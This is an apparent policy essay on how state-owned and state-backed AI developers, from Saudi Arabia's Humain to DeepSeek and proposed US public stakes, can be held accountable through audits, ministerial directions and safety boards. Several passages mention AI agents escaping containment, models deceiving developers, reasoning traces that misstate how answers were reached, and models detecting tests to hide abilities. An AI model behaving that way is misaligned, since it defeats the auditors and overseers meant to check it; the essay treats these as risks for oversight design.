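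Humain's disclosures have the most gaps. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund launched the company in May 2025 to build data centres and develop the ALLaM Arabic language models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs Humain, the sovereign fund that owns it, and the national data and AI authority, which built the first ALLaM models. If Humain released a model with weak safeguards, nearly every Saudi body that could ask for an explanation would answer to Humain's chairman. In October 2025, the state oil company Aramco agreed in outline to buy a minority stake in Humain. Aramco is publicly listed, so its accounts may eventually include some information about Humain's finances.

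The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, was one of 16 developers that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the following February. METR, a research organisation that tracks these documents, listed twelve companies that had published one by the end of 2025. The list included G42, another Abu Dhabi developer with state investors, but not the institute. The promise was voluntary, so nobody could penalise the institute for this.

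China Telecom and Sber face more of the ordinary financial controls because investors can buy their shares, but these controls reveal little about AI. China Telecom has annual revenue of more than 500 billion yuan, so its AI subsidiary, which makes the TeleChat models, is a tiny part of the group accounts. Sber, Russia's largest bank, makes the GigaChat models. Since 2022, Russian rules have let sanctioned companies withhold some information they would otherwise have to publish.

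Sber is also a rare example of a government separating a company's owner from its regulator. Russia's central bank used to own a majority of Sber while also supervising it as a bank. It sold its stake to the government in 2020, partly to end this conflict of interest. But the separation covers Sber's banking business, and a bank supervisor has no particular reason to ask how Sber tested its GigaChat AI model.

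Apertus is by far the most open of the five. Switzerland's two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data. Outsiders can check whether the data include a particular website, or study when during training the model acquired some ability. Journalists can also request documents from the universities. The Federal Audit Office examines the universities' finances, but no body is responsible for judging whether Apertus was safe to release. On Bovens's definition, Apertus is therefore very transparent but only partly accountable.

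All five developers have published the weights of at least one model, so outsiders can test these models for dangerous abilities without permission. However, they can do this only after the release, and the weights do not show who approved the release or what that person knew at the time.

Some of the missing safety policies are less alarming given the size of the models. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a sixteenth of the American threshold. Falcon 180B, which the Abu Dhabi institute released in 2023, comes to about 4 × 10²⁴. Neither model would count as a frontier model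 under the Illinois law even if the law covered governments.

For the same reason, the table does not show that state ownership makes developers secretive about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks and long reports on their models, but they build more dangerous models, and California has required frameworks from large developers since January 2026. State-backed laboratories that publish are a better comparison. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government supports, published a framework for frontier risks in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. State backing evidently does not prevent a laboratory from publishing a safety framework, even in China, which discloses little about its state companies.

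### China's small stakes and DeepSeek

The Chinese state does not own most of the country's leading AI developers. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, studied how it influences them instead, using company constitutions, procurement contracts, and regulations. Their cases include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the speech technology company iFlytek. They describe the state in three roles:

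- As an investor, it typically holds a minority stake. It influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, which carry special rights, while private managers, often the founders, run the business.
- As a regulator, the central government sets goals, and local governments mostly encourage companies to pursue them with subsidies, tax breaks and grants. The companies also help to shape the rules.
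- As a customer, it restricts what companies may do with government data, so they often train their products on public, synthetic or their own data.

Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". The documents support the claim that it is collaborative better than the claim that it is not necessarily autocratic. An official who can withhold a subsidy, a contract and a licence may not need to put an instruction in writing, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public information does not capture every channel of state influence. Still, their findings suggest that a list of Chinese state-owned companies would miss most of the state's influence over AI.

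DeepSeek is the most important recent example. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it from his hedge fund for years and refused outside money. In 2026, China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested in the company. Company registry data in etnet's *DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資* (2026) list the fund among the investors in a round of about 51 billion yuan, dated 16 June.

According to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*, investors other than the state fund had to put their money into a partnership that Liang managed. They received no votes and had to stay invested for at least five years. The state fund invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, kept its votes and was free to sell earlier. At a valuation of just over $50 billion, its stake would be about 0.3%.

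State companies joined a second funding round in November, which raised about 105.5 billion yuan. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東* reports that state investors provided more than a fifth of the money, although others stayed out because of the partnership structure. China Telecom and its rival China Mobile both invested, even though China Telecom trains its own models. Registry figures in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地* imply that China Mobile's investment arm indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek. That is more than four times the state fund's original share, but the investment arm apparently has no vote.

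None of this makes DeepSeek state-owned. IT之家 reports that Liang directly and indirectly holds about 67% of the company. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's constitution, so Liang can probably make even these decisions alone.

The state fund's 0.3% vote is too small to decide anything, but being a direct shareholder may still be valuable. Chinese law lets shareholders in a company like DeepSeek inspect its minutes and financial reports and ask to see its books. Investors in the partnership hold their stakes indirectly, and World Journal reports they received limited information. The state fund may therefore be one of the few outsiders that can question DeepSeek's managers and expect an answer. The public gains little unless the fund discloses what it learns.

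The public has learned about DeepSeek's finances mainly by accident. DeepSeek never announced its first funding round, and as a private company it has no routine duty to disclose anything, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. One of the first official documents to imply a valuation was a notice from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had bought a 0.0114% interest through a fund and had to report it because it is publicly listed. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and a prospectus with audited accounts would probably reveal more about its finances than the state's investment has.

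### South Korea's abandoned majority

South Korea tried to keep public control of a national AI computing centre but found no one willing to build it on those terms. Under the original plan, state-backed institutions would own 51% of the project company, while private investors would own 49%, provide much of the money and run the centre (Kim, 2026, *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*).

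Two rounds of tendering produced no viable bidder. The companies would have carried most of the commercial risk, including the risk that expensive chips would soon be out of date. They would also have had to reserve capacity for universities and start-ups that could not pay full price. The state could have outvoted them on any of these matters.

The government reopened the competition in September 2025 with the public share below 30%. A group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's technology services arm, was the only bidder and signed in May 2026. Public institutions supplied 29% of the initial 400 billion won in equity, and Samsung SDS supplied 30%.

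Even without a majority, the state could keep control over important decisions. For example, a shareholder agreement could give it a veto over cutting the universities' share of the computing. But the government has not published the agreements in full. Kim lists what remains unknown, including how many directors the public institutions appoint, which decisions need their consent, and how the company will handle contracts with its own shareholders. Those contracts matter because several members of the group could sell the company construction or cloud services. Kim adds that the agreements may contain strong protections, and argues that the ministry could publish an outline of them without revealing prices.

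The smaller stake may also have made public audits of the centre optional. South Korea's public auditor must examine corporations in which the state holds at least half of the capital, but can choose whether to examine those in which it holds less. The centre moved from the first group to the second if holdings by state-backed institutions count towards the state's share.

The centre will supply computing, so it will have few safety results to report. The models come from a separate programme that supports four private teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies. The government also buys processors, which cloud companies install and run. In the 2025 purchase, 10,456 of the 13,136 processors were for government use and the cloud companies kept the rest. According to Kim, the ministry has published these numbers but no calculation of whether the companies' share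 is a fair price for their work. The companies already record waiting times and unused hours, so they could publish totals without exposing anyone's model.

### Other funders and coordinators

Britain's government set up a Sovereign AI unit in its science department in 2025, with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Because the unit began inside a ministry, the National Audit Office and freedom of information law covered it from the start, but they do not cover the companies that receive the money.

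India has chosen a private start-up, Sarvam, to build a national language model, and in 2025 it offered the company the use of 4,096 advanced chips for six months. India's freedom of information law covers non-governmental organisations that the government "substantially" finances. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that ordinary subsidies and grants count as substantial finance only if the body would struggle to exist without them. A company that could not have trained its model without public chips might meet that test, but one with plenty of private investors probably would not.

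AI Malaysia Berhad and China's National Data Group are coordinators and suppliers of data, so it would mean little if either did not publish a safety report. If the Malaysian state owns most of AI Malaysia Berhad, a royal order could bring the company under the Auditor-General's new powers, but the audit findings could still become an official secret.

### American proposals for a public share

The US government does not own a frontier developer. Two proposals in 2026 would have given it shares in several, and the main precedent is its stake in Intel.

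| | Intel deal, 2025 | OpenAI's offer, 2026 | Senator Sanders's bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | Nearly 10% | 5% | 50% |
| What the government pays | $8.9 billion | No payment reported | Nothing; companies hand over shares as a tax |
| Votes | With Intel's board, apart from limited exceptions | Not reported | Full votes, which must serve goals listed in the bill |
| Board seats | None | Not reported | In proportion to the stake |
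| Position in December 2026 | In force | No deal announced | Not law |

The Intel deal used money from existing programmes, with $5.7 billion from grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Intel announced at the time that the government would have no board seat or special rights to information. The government also dropped its right to reclaim some earlier grants or share in profits from the projects they funded. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the deal for failing to secure worker protections, according to SAN, a news site.

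The government therefore became Intel's largest shareholder while giving up some of the conditions that had let it hold the company to account. A grant contract can require a company to report on its progress and return the money if it breaks its promises, whereas a shareholder with no special rights gets the same reports as everyone else and can sell its shares. The deal does include one protection, which lets the government buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its chip factories.

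OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it is unclear whether the other companies would agree. Reports from the time do not say whether the fund could vote its shares or demand information. Without either right, it would give the public a financial interest in OpenAI but no way to question its managers.

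The shares could also take a long time to produce any income. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of that year on revenue of $4.3 billion, although more than half of the loss came from an accounting revaluation rather than spending. Private investors have been willing to cover such losses so far. Outlook Business notes that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

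If private investors became unwilling to fund OpenAI, a public stake would give the government a reason to step in. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for loans to buy chips, then withdrew the remark. Altman said that the company did not want government guarantees, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout. The government would find it harder to rule one out credibly if it owned $42.6 billion of OpenAI's shares. The offer could therefore soften OpenAI's budget constraint even if the agreement didn't mention a rescue.

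Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the shares of any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Companies would have to separate their AI business from their other business within 90 days. The definition of AI business includes data centres and advanced robotics, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Tesla, Nvidia and Dell among the companies the bill would affect.

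Seven commissioners would manage the shares. The President would nominate them from names that Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They and their representatives on company boards would have to vote for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this conflicts with the financial interests of other shareholders.

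This is the only one of the three arrangements that would clearly create a new forum for accountability. Directors representing the commission could ask to see a model's test results before its release and vote against releasing it. They would make up half of the board or close to it, so they might lose the vote, but they could make managers explain the decision to people the managers did not choose. This seems like a lot to expect of them, since the bill requires AI industry experience for only one of the seven seats and reserves none for an AI safety expert.

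### Arguments over the American proposals

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, argues that the public deserves a share because AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that Norway's and Alaska's funds hold money from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The dispute is mostly about who deserves the profits, and resolving it would not settle whether public ownership would make AI developers more careful.

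Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". Cronyism usually means that officials and favoured companies trade benefits, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. In that sense, the charge fits individually negotiated deals better than a bill that applies one rule to every company above a threshold. The Intel deal involved the kind of private bargaining that a general law is supposed to prevent. CBS News reports that Trump announced the stake days after calling for the chief executive's resignation, and said he had suggested the 10% himself.

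Thierer's worry is more justified once the public owns the shares. The bill would pay 5% of the fund's value to the public each year. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 a year for each American. Reason's headline incorrectly gives this as a monthly figure. A safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would reduce everyone's payment by about $100. Voters, including many who had never thought about AI safety, would complain to politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would still notice smaller payments.

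Reason also argues that it is contradictory for a fund to depend on profits but have to vote against them. The bill partly addresses this by listing financial solvency as one of the goals. It does not specify how much profit the commissioners should give up for how much safety, so they could defend almost any vote, which would make it hard for Congress to judge whether they had done their job.

Owning half of every large developer could help with safety by giving the owner much less interest in a race between them, though neither side in these exchanges mentions this. Suppose one company delays a risky model and loses $10 billion in value, while its rivals gain $8 billion because customers switch to them. The company's private shareholders lose in proportion, and will press for a quick release. A fund that owned half of all the companies would lose $5 billion and gain $4 billion, so the delay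 would cost it only $1 billion. The fund would also have less interest in the companies competing on price, which is presumably one reason the bill directs commissioners to vote for fair competition.

Kalash would allow a public stake if firewalls separated the government's roles, but somebody would have to maintain them. Sanders's commission would be part of the Treasury, and its independence would depend on whether a president could dismiss commissioners at will, a power that American courts have been reconsidering. A firewall also would not protect a company from political pressure unrelated to share ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic faced such pressure in 2026, when the government owned no part of either.

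### Control without shares

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with an export control directive, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). The government cleared it to restore access at the end of the month. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, a source told CNN (Ziady).

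News of OpenAI's 5% offer came out two days after Anthropic announced that the restrictions had ended. There is no public evidence that OpenAI made the offer in exchange for gentler treatment, and Altman had first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, well before these restrictions. Avcioglu does report, however, that OpenAI wanted to ease political pressure. The timing is still a problem because when a company needs a government's approval to release a product and offers that government shares worth tens of billions of dollars in the same weeks, outsiders cannot tell whether the approval was about safety.

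Trump signed an order for voluntary government vetting of new models, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. California can require a developer to publish its safety framework, while the federal officials who decide whether to hold back its model keep their testing framework secret. A public stake would add a financial interest to decisions that the public already cannot check.

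By December little had come of the proposals. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said he might do it (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* adds that he flatly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the 5% stake in OpenAI as something Altman had discussed in July. By then Trump was talking about a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, but said he had not raised it with the company.

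Sanders's bill had not had a committee hearing when SAN reported on it in July, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, but a president can veto a bill. Their victory will probably matter sooner for oversight of the government's existing stakes. Some Democrats had asked for documents about several of these deals earlier in the year, and as a majority they can issue subpoenas. CBS News quotes DeHaven's prediction that the new Congress will investigate the deals.

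OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to list their shares. Listing would require them to publish audited accounts and tell investors about serious risks, whether or not the government bought shares.

### Disclosing containment failures

In summer 2026, private laboratories and a state body, the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed containment failures, in which AI agents got out of the environments meant to confine them. The institute is part of Britain's science department and tests other developers' models. Its disclosure shows that state bodies can be open about embarrassing failures.

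The laboratories and the institute had different duties about when to disclose. California's 15-day deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, which are narrowly defined. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped from a test and hurt nobody might not qualify, and the laboratory could then choose when to disclose it. Britain has no AI law that sets a similar deadline for the institute.

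The public has more power to get details from the institute than from private laboratories such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Anyone can send the institute's department a freedom of information request and should normally get an answer within 20 working days. Private laboratories aren't subject to such requests, so an outsider who finds their accounts too vague has to hope that a regulator, a court or a journalist gets more detail.

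The institute's openness may not be a good guide to how a state-owned developer would behave. The institute doesn't sell models or compete with rivals, and its job is to find failures. A national laboratory whose minister had just promised a launch date would have much more to lose by publishing the same report.

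## Which safeguards would have to be rebuilt for frontier AI

A government that exempts its AI developer from ordinary controls can replace them with other safeguards, and working versions of most of these safeguards already exist in some country's law. Nobody wrote these rules for AI, so they would need changes, especially because published model weights cannot be recalled.

### Making ministers sign for their decisions

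If a minister can order a release by telephone, it may be impossible to establish later who decided. New Zealand and Britain both have rules that get ministers to put such orders in writing.

New Zealand's *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986* leaves operating decisions to a state company's board. Each year the board writes a three-year statement of corporate intent, which includes the company's objectives, the scope of its activities and its performance targets. The two ministers who hold the shares can change these parts against the board's wishes, but they have to consult the board first and then send it a written notice, which a minister must put before parliament within 12 sitting days. If the government wants the company to supply goods or services to anyone, it has to sign an agreement and pay all or part of the price, so there would be a contract on record if a minister wanted a data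 centre in a marginal constituency.

If a state AI developer promised in its statement not to release any frontier model until a safety auditor had reported, ministers could drop that promise only through a notice that opposition members could read.

The Act also prevents some accidental gaps. The Auditor-General audits every state enterprise. When the government adds a company to the list of state enterprises by order, the same order must bring it under the freedom of information law and the Ombudsman. Britain's ARIA, by contrast, was not covered by freedom of information law because ministers never put it on a list. Otherwise, New Zealand's state enterprises follow the same law as private companies, according to *State-owned Enterprises Act* in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia.

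The notice rule is easier to avoid. It covers only orders about the statement and the dividend, so a minister can telephone the chief executive without giving notice. The chief executive would take the call seriously, because ministers also have a shareholder's ordinary powers and appoint the directors. When notice is required, it is due within twelve sitting days. New Zealand's parliament usually sits three days a week, so the notice could appear four weeks after the order, or later if there is a recess. If the company breaks its own statement, any contract it signed remains valid.

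British officials have a stronger tool. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the accounting officer must check proposals against four standards: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a proposal fails one and the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask for a ministerial direction, a formal written instruction to proceed. The official must then obey, and the minister becomes accountable for the decision. Copies go to two parliamentary committees, the head of the National Audit Office and the Treasury. The government also publishes the letters unless it decides the public interest requires secrecy.

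In June 2020 British ministers wanted to invest up to $500 million to help buy the satellite company OneWeb out of an American bankruptcy. In *OneWeb request for ministerial direction*, Beckett (2020), the acting head of the business department, warned that the government could lose the whole sum and that the purchase did not meet the value for money standard. The minister replied the same day in *OneWeb ministerial direction* (Sharma, 2020), citing the possible benefits for British influence and ordering officials to proceed. Both letters were published on 22 July (BEIS, *Ministerial direction for the purchase of OneWeb*, 2020). A parliamentary committee opened an inquiry, according to a UK Parliament hearing transcript.

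None of the four standards concerns harm to the public. For an AI developer, the law would have to add a fifth, for instance that a release complies with the developer's published safety framework. The chief executive could not then approve a model that had failed its tests unless a minister gave a direction.

The rule depends heavily on the official's willingness to ask for a direction. Prospect's *No minister*, which counts 89 directions since 1990, notes that asking for one may damage an official's career, while ministers rarely suffer even if the decision was wrong. A year without directions could mean that ministers made no doubtful decisions or that officials kept quiet. At an AI developer, it would be safer if the auditor's written objection automatically required a direction, so that a compliant chief executive could not avoid asking for one.

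Secrecy is the other problem. *Ministerial Directions*, the government's list of directions, states that since 2011 the government has presumed it will publish them. But when a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray replied for the Treasury that it does not publish such information (*Ministerial Powers*, 2026). Directions to an AI laboratory would probably often be confidential, and the public would not know how many there were.

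### Separating the owner from the regulator

A ministry that holds a developer's shares and also enforces its safety rules has a financial reason to enforce them leniently. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which governments revised in 2024, asks states to separate ownership from regulation. It aims to make state firms at least as accountable to the public as a listed company should be to its shareholders. The OECD acknowledges that countries follow the guidelines to very different degrees.

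The United States made this separation for civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until 1974, when Congress transferred regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress did not extend the separation to the nuclear weapons plants.

New Zealand's Crown Entities Act (New Zealand Legislation, 2026) groups public bodies by how far ministers can direct them. Ministers can order some bodies to carry out government policy, but can only require others to take it into account. They cannot direct independent Crown entities on policy unless another law allows it. A government could put its AI safety regulator in the independent group and its AI developer in one of the others.

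Kalash proposes a stricter separation for public stakes in private AI companies. A ring-fenced public wealth fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI could hold them. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended. It would either take no board seats or fill them with independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate. General laws would set the safety rules, and independent regulators and courts would enforce them.

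This works well for a stake of 5%, but less well if the state owns the whole developer. If nobody could vote its shares, the managers would have no owner to answer to, which is the passive ownership that the OECD warns about. Trustees with a purely financial mandate would also tend to favour an early release. A wholly owned developer needs an active owner, perhaps a specialist agency under the finance ministry, and a regulator that reports to the legislature.

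Formal separation between a state-owned developer and its regulator can mean little if one person oversees both. Saudi Arabia's Humain and the national AI authority, for example, are separate organisations with the same chairman. A regulator needs its own budget from the legislature, and its head needs a fixed term that a minister cannot cut short. Even then, a prime minister who wants a model released can put pressure on both the developer and the regulator, and only publicity or a court is likely to prevent this.

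### Auditing the accounts

During the Depression and the Second World War, US agencies set up many corporations to lend, build and buy things. Some agencies incorporated them under the laws of individual states without asking Congress. The Supreme Court later said in the Amtrak case that, by the end of the war, their number and lack of accountability had got out of hand.

Congress responded with two laws in 1945. The first, from February, required audits of all government corporations, with reports to Congress (U.S. Congress, 1945). The second, the *Government Corporation Control Act* (U.S. Congress, 1945), followed in December and made audit part of a broader system. Wholly owned corporations had to submit annual budget plans to the Bureau of the Budget, part of the President's office, which passed them on to Congress. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined their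 spending. Agencies also needed Congress's permission to create or acquire more corporations. In his signing statement, President Harry Truman predicted that the Act would increase control over the corporations without making them less useful (Truman Library, 1945).

These rules would make it harder to rescue a federal AI corporation quietly. If it needed another $10 billion for a training run, the request would appear in a budget that Congress could debate. Government corporations must also make all their records available for audit, according to notes on the current law at CustomsMobile.

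The Act lists the corporations it applies to, so its controls may not cover a new one if Congress does not add it to the list. GAO's *Congress Should Consider Revising Basic Corporate Control Laws*, from the early 1980s, found that 23 corporations, about half of those in existence, were outside the Act's accountability rules. A minority government stake, such as the one in Intel, does not bring a company under the Act either.

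Even a perfect audit of an AI developer's accounts would reveal little about its models. The auditor could confirm that the developer had spent €40 million on safety testing, but not whether the tests could detect a dangerous ability or whether managers had ignored the results.

### What a safety audit needs

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed plan for controls inside a state AI laboratory. It assumes that the US government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking, but takes no position on whether the government should do so. The proposals are reasonable because they draw on interviews with experts and on practice in other industries, but nobody has yet tested them in an AI laboratory.

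Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the inspectors general of American agencies and the GAO are a useful foundation but probably lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI project. The plan's suggested remedy is a special inspector general with expert staff. Congress created such posts for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

Whoever does the audit will need access to several things that a financial auditor never asks for:

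- **Models.** The auditor needs the version that the developer plans to release, earlier versions, and one without safeguards. A model that politely refuses to help with an attack may still know how to carry one out, and anybody who has the weights can try to remove the refusals.
- **Logs.** These should cover every test, including failed ones, and what the model did when staff used it inside the laboratory. Otherwise a developer could repeat a test until the model passed and report only the last attempt.
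- **Staff.** The auditor has to be able to question engineers without their managers present.
- **Computing.** Reading the developer's own results is not enough, and rerunning tests on a large model is expensive.

Auditors need a lot of computing to find rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, an auditor who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor needs to run about 30,000 tasks. At $20 of computing per task, testing for this one kind of failure costs about $600,000. If the auditor has to ask the developer for the computing, the developer can limit what the audit finds by providing too little or providing it slowly.

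Full access may still not be enough for an auditor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it, but this reasoning can leave out steps and does not always match how the model reached its answer.

A developer could therefore hand over every log and the auditor might still not know why a model behaved as it did. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that some models can detect when they are being tested, and might then hide an ability or behave better than usual. An honest safety auditor will sometimes have to report that the evidence is inconclusive, and the law should not treat such a report as a pass.

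The auditor's independence matters as much as its access. To prevent a repeat of 1MDB's changes of auditor, a state developer's safety auditor should have a fixed term, and neither the developer nor the ministry should appoint it. US inspectors general do not quite meet this standard, since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An officer of the legislature, like the head of Britain's National Audit Office, is better protected. The shortage of qualified people is the hardest problem to fix. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people have experience of both AI and auditing, and many of those who do will have worked for the developers.

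### A board with the power to refuse

An auditor can object to a release but cannot prevent it. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to block releases. It would be modelled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members must by law have recognised expertise. No more than three of them can belong to the same party. The nuclear board can only advise, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding.

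At each of these points, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough:

1. before the main training run starts
2. after it ends, but before the further training that adds skills and safeguards
3. before staff use the model inside the project
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing

The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. The team would have no role in managing the risk, so it would have less reason to understate the probability.

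Danger can also arise between these points. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that technical teams report to the board every quarter, whenever the computing used grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted immediately through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the halt in writing within about an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line.

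This power could help a saboteur or simply annoy everyone. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a milder version in which staff request a pause and the audit or risk team quickly reviews the request. Most governments would probably accept this version. The review would slow the response to an emergency, though a team on permanent duty could limit the delay.

A more basic difficulty with the plan, which Hastings-Woodhouse admits, is that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A board that followed the rules strictly would therefore have to pause the project, perhaps for a long time. A government that set up the project to beat a rival would be under great pressure to weaken the board, for example by appointing members who accept weaker evidence. The proposed law can require members to be experts, but experts disagree widely about how dangerous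 advanced AI is, and a President could choose the more optimistic ones.

It would also be hard to keep the board to its role of judging technical safety and leaving strategy to others, because how much risk is acceptable may depend on what a rival is doing. The plan leaves most oversight inside the government, so it does little for a hospital abroad harmed by a badly tested model. The hospital would still need a court or its own country's regulator.

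### What the public sees and what stays secret

A state AI laboratory will have some secrets worth keeping. A complete audit report, for example, might explain how to get a model to design a weapon. But governments also use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts, as in Mozambique, where the companies with hidden debts would not say what they had bought. One answer is to publish some of the information and restrict the rest to a legislative committee with security clearance.

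| | Public tier | Closed tier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The rules and who enforces them | Test questions that would help somebody cheat |
| Safety audit | The verdict, and whether the auditor saw everything it asked for | The full report |
| Incidents | How many there were and how serious | Technical details |
| Ministerial directions | The date of each one and the model concerned | Secret reasons |

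The British rule on directions already works a little like this. Confidential directions still go to the committees and the public auditor, and the official has to explain when it should become possible to publish them. In New Zealand, a state enterprise can leave information out of its reports only if it could also refuse to release it under the freedom of information law. That is better than letting the minister or the company decide what is sensitive.

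A government can use a closed tier to hide bad news. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reads classified material, but its reports go to the prime minister before publication. Its report on Russian interference reached Boris Johnson in October 2019 and was not published until July 2020, after a general election. A committee that oversees an AI developer should be able to publish its overall conclusion by a fixed date, even if the government objects to some of the details. Malaysia's committee lacked this freedom over the audit of 1MDB.

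The committee also needs ways to learn what managers leave out. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that has to resolve complaints and not just record them. Three people from outside the employee's chain of command, ideally with relevant expertise, would review the concern. Someone else could present it to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal.

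American law protects a contractor who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but such a danger is hard to prove about a model that has not hurt anyone. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering protection for anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The law would also have to name someone outside a secret laboratory, such as the cleared committee, to whom its staff could lawfully give classified information.

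Kalash adds a useful precaution, which is to have a third party hold copies of safety documents in escrow. If the developer entered special administration, the administrators would then have its test records from the first day. Escrow would also make it harder to alter a record after an accident. However, the third party would need very good security, since the documents could be valuable to an attacker.

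Finally, exemptions should expire, because one without an end date stays in force even when everybody has forgotten the reason for it. Britain has put time limits on the law governing its armed forces for centuries. That law lapses unless Parliament extends it each year and passes a new act every five years. If an AI developer's exemption from tendering rules ended after three years, ministers would have to explain why it still needed one. Renewal can become a formality, as it mostly has for the armed forces, but even an easy vote gives critics a date to prepare for, and the government has to win it.

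### Public AI and the fear of surveillance

Some people want governments to build AI because they think this would make it more accountable. *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, a 2026 essay by Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence months earlier but had not told the police. Sanders and Schneier argue that companies make such decisions in secret and in their own interest, while a public developer could settle questions about privacy, copyright or police use through democratic processes. They cite Switzerland's Apertus as proof that a country can build a useful public model for a small fraction of what the big companies spend.

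Hannaford (2026), in a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, replies that they have merely assumed that governments are more transparent than companies. His main fear is surveillance, because people ask chatbots about their health, doubts and politics, and a state that ran the chatbot could read the questions. He also worries that officials would influence the answers, and that people who suspected surveillance or influence would censor themselves. He wants police to need a warrant to access any of this data.

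Hannaford is right about the assumption. The Swiss universities are open, but Turkey and Indonesia have both used legislation to keep public auditors away from state companies. Public ownership makes democratic oversight possible, but a government has to pass further laws before anyone can exercise it.

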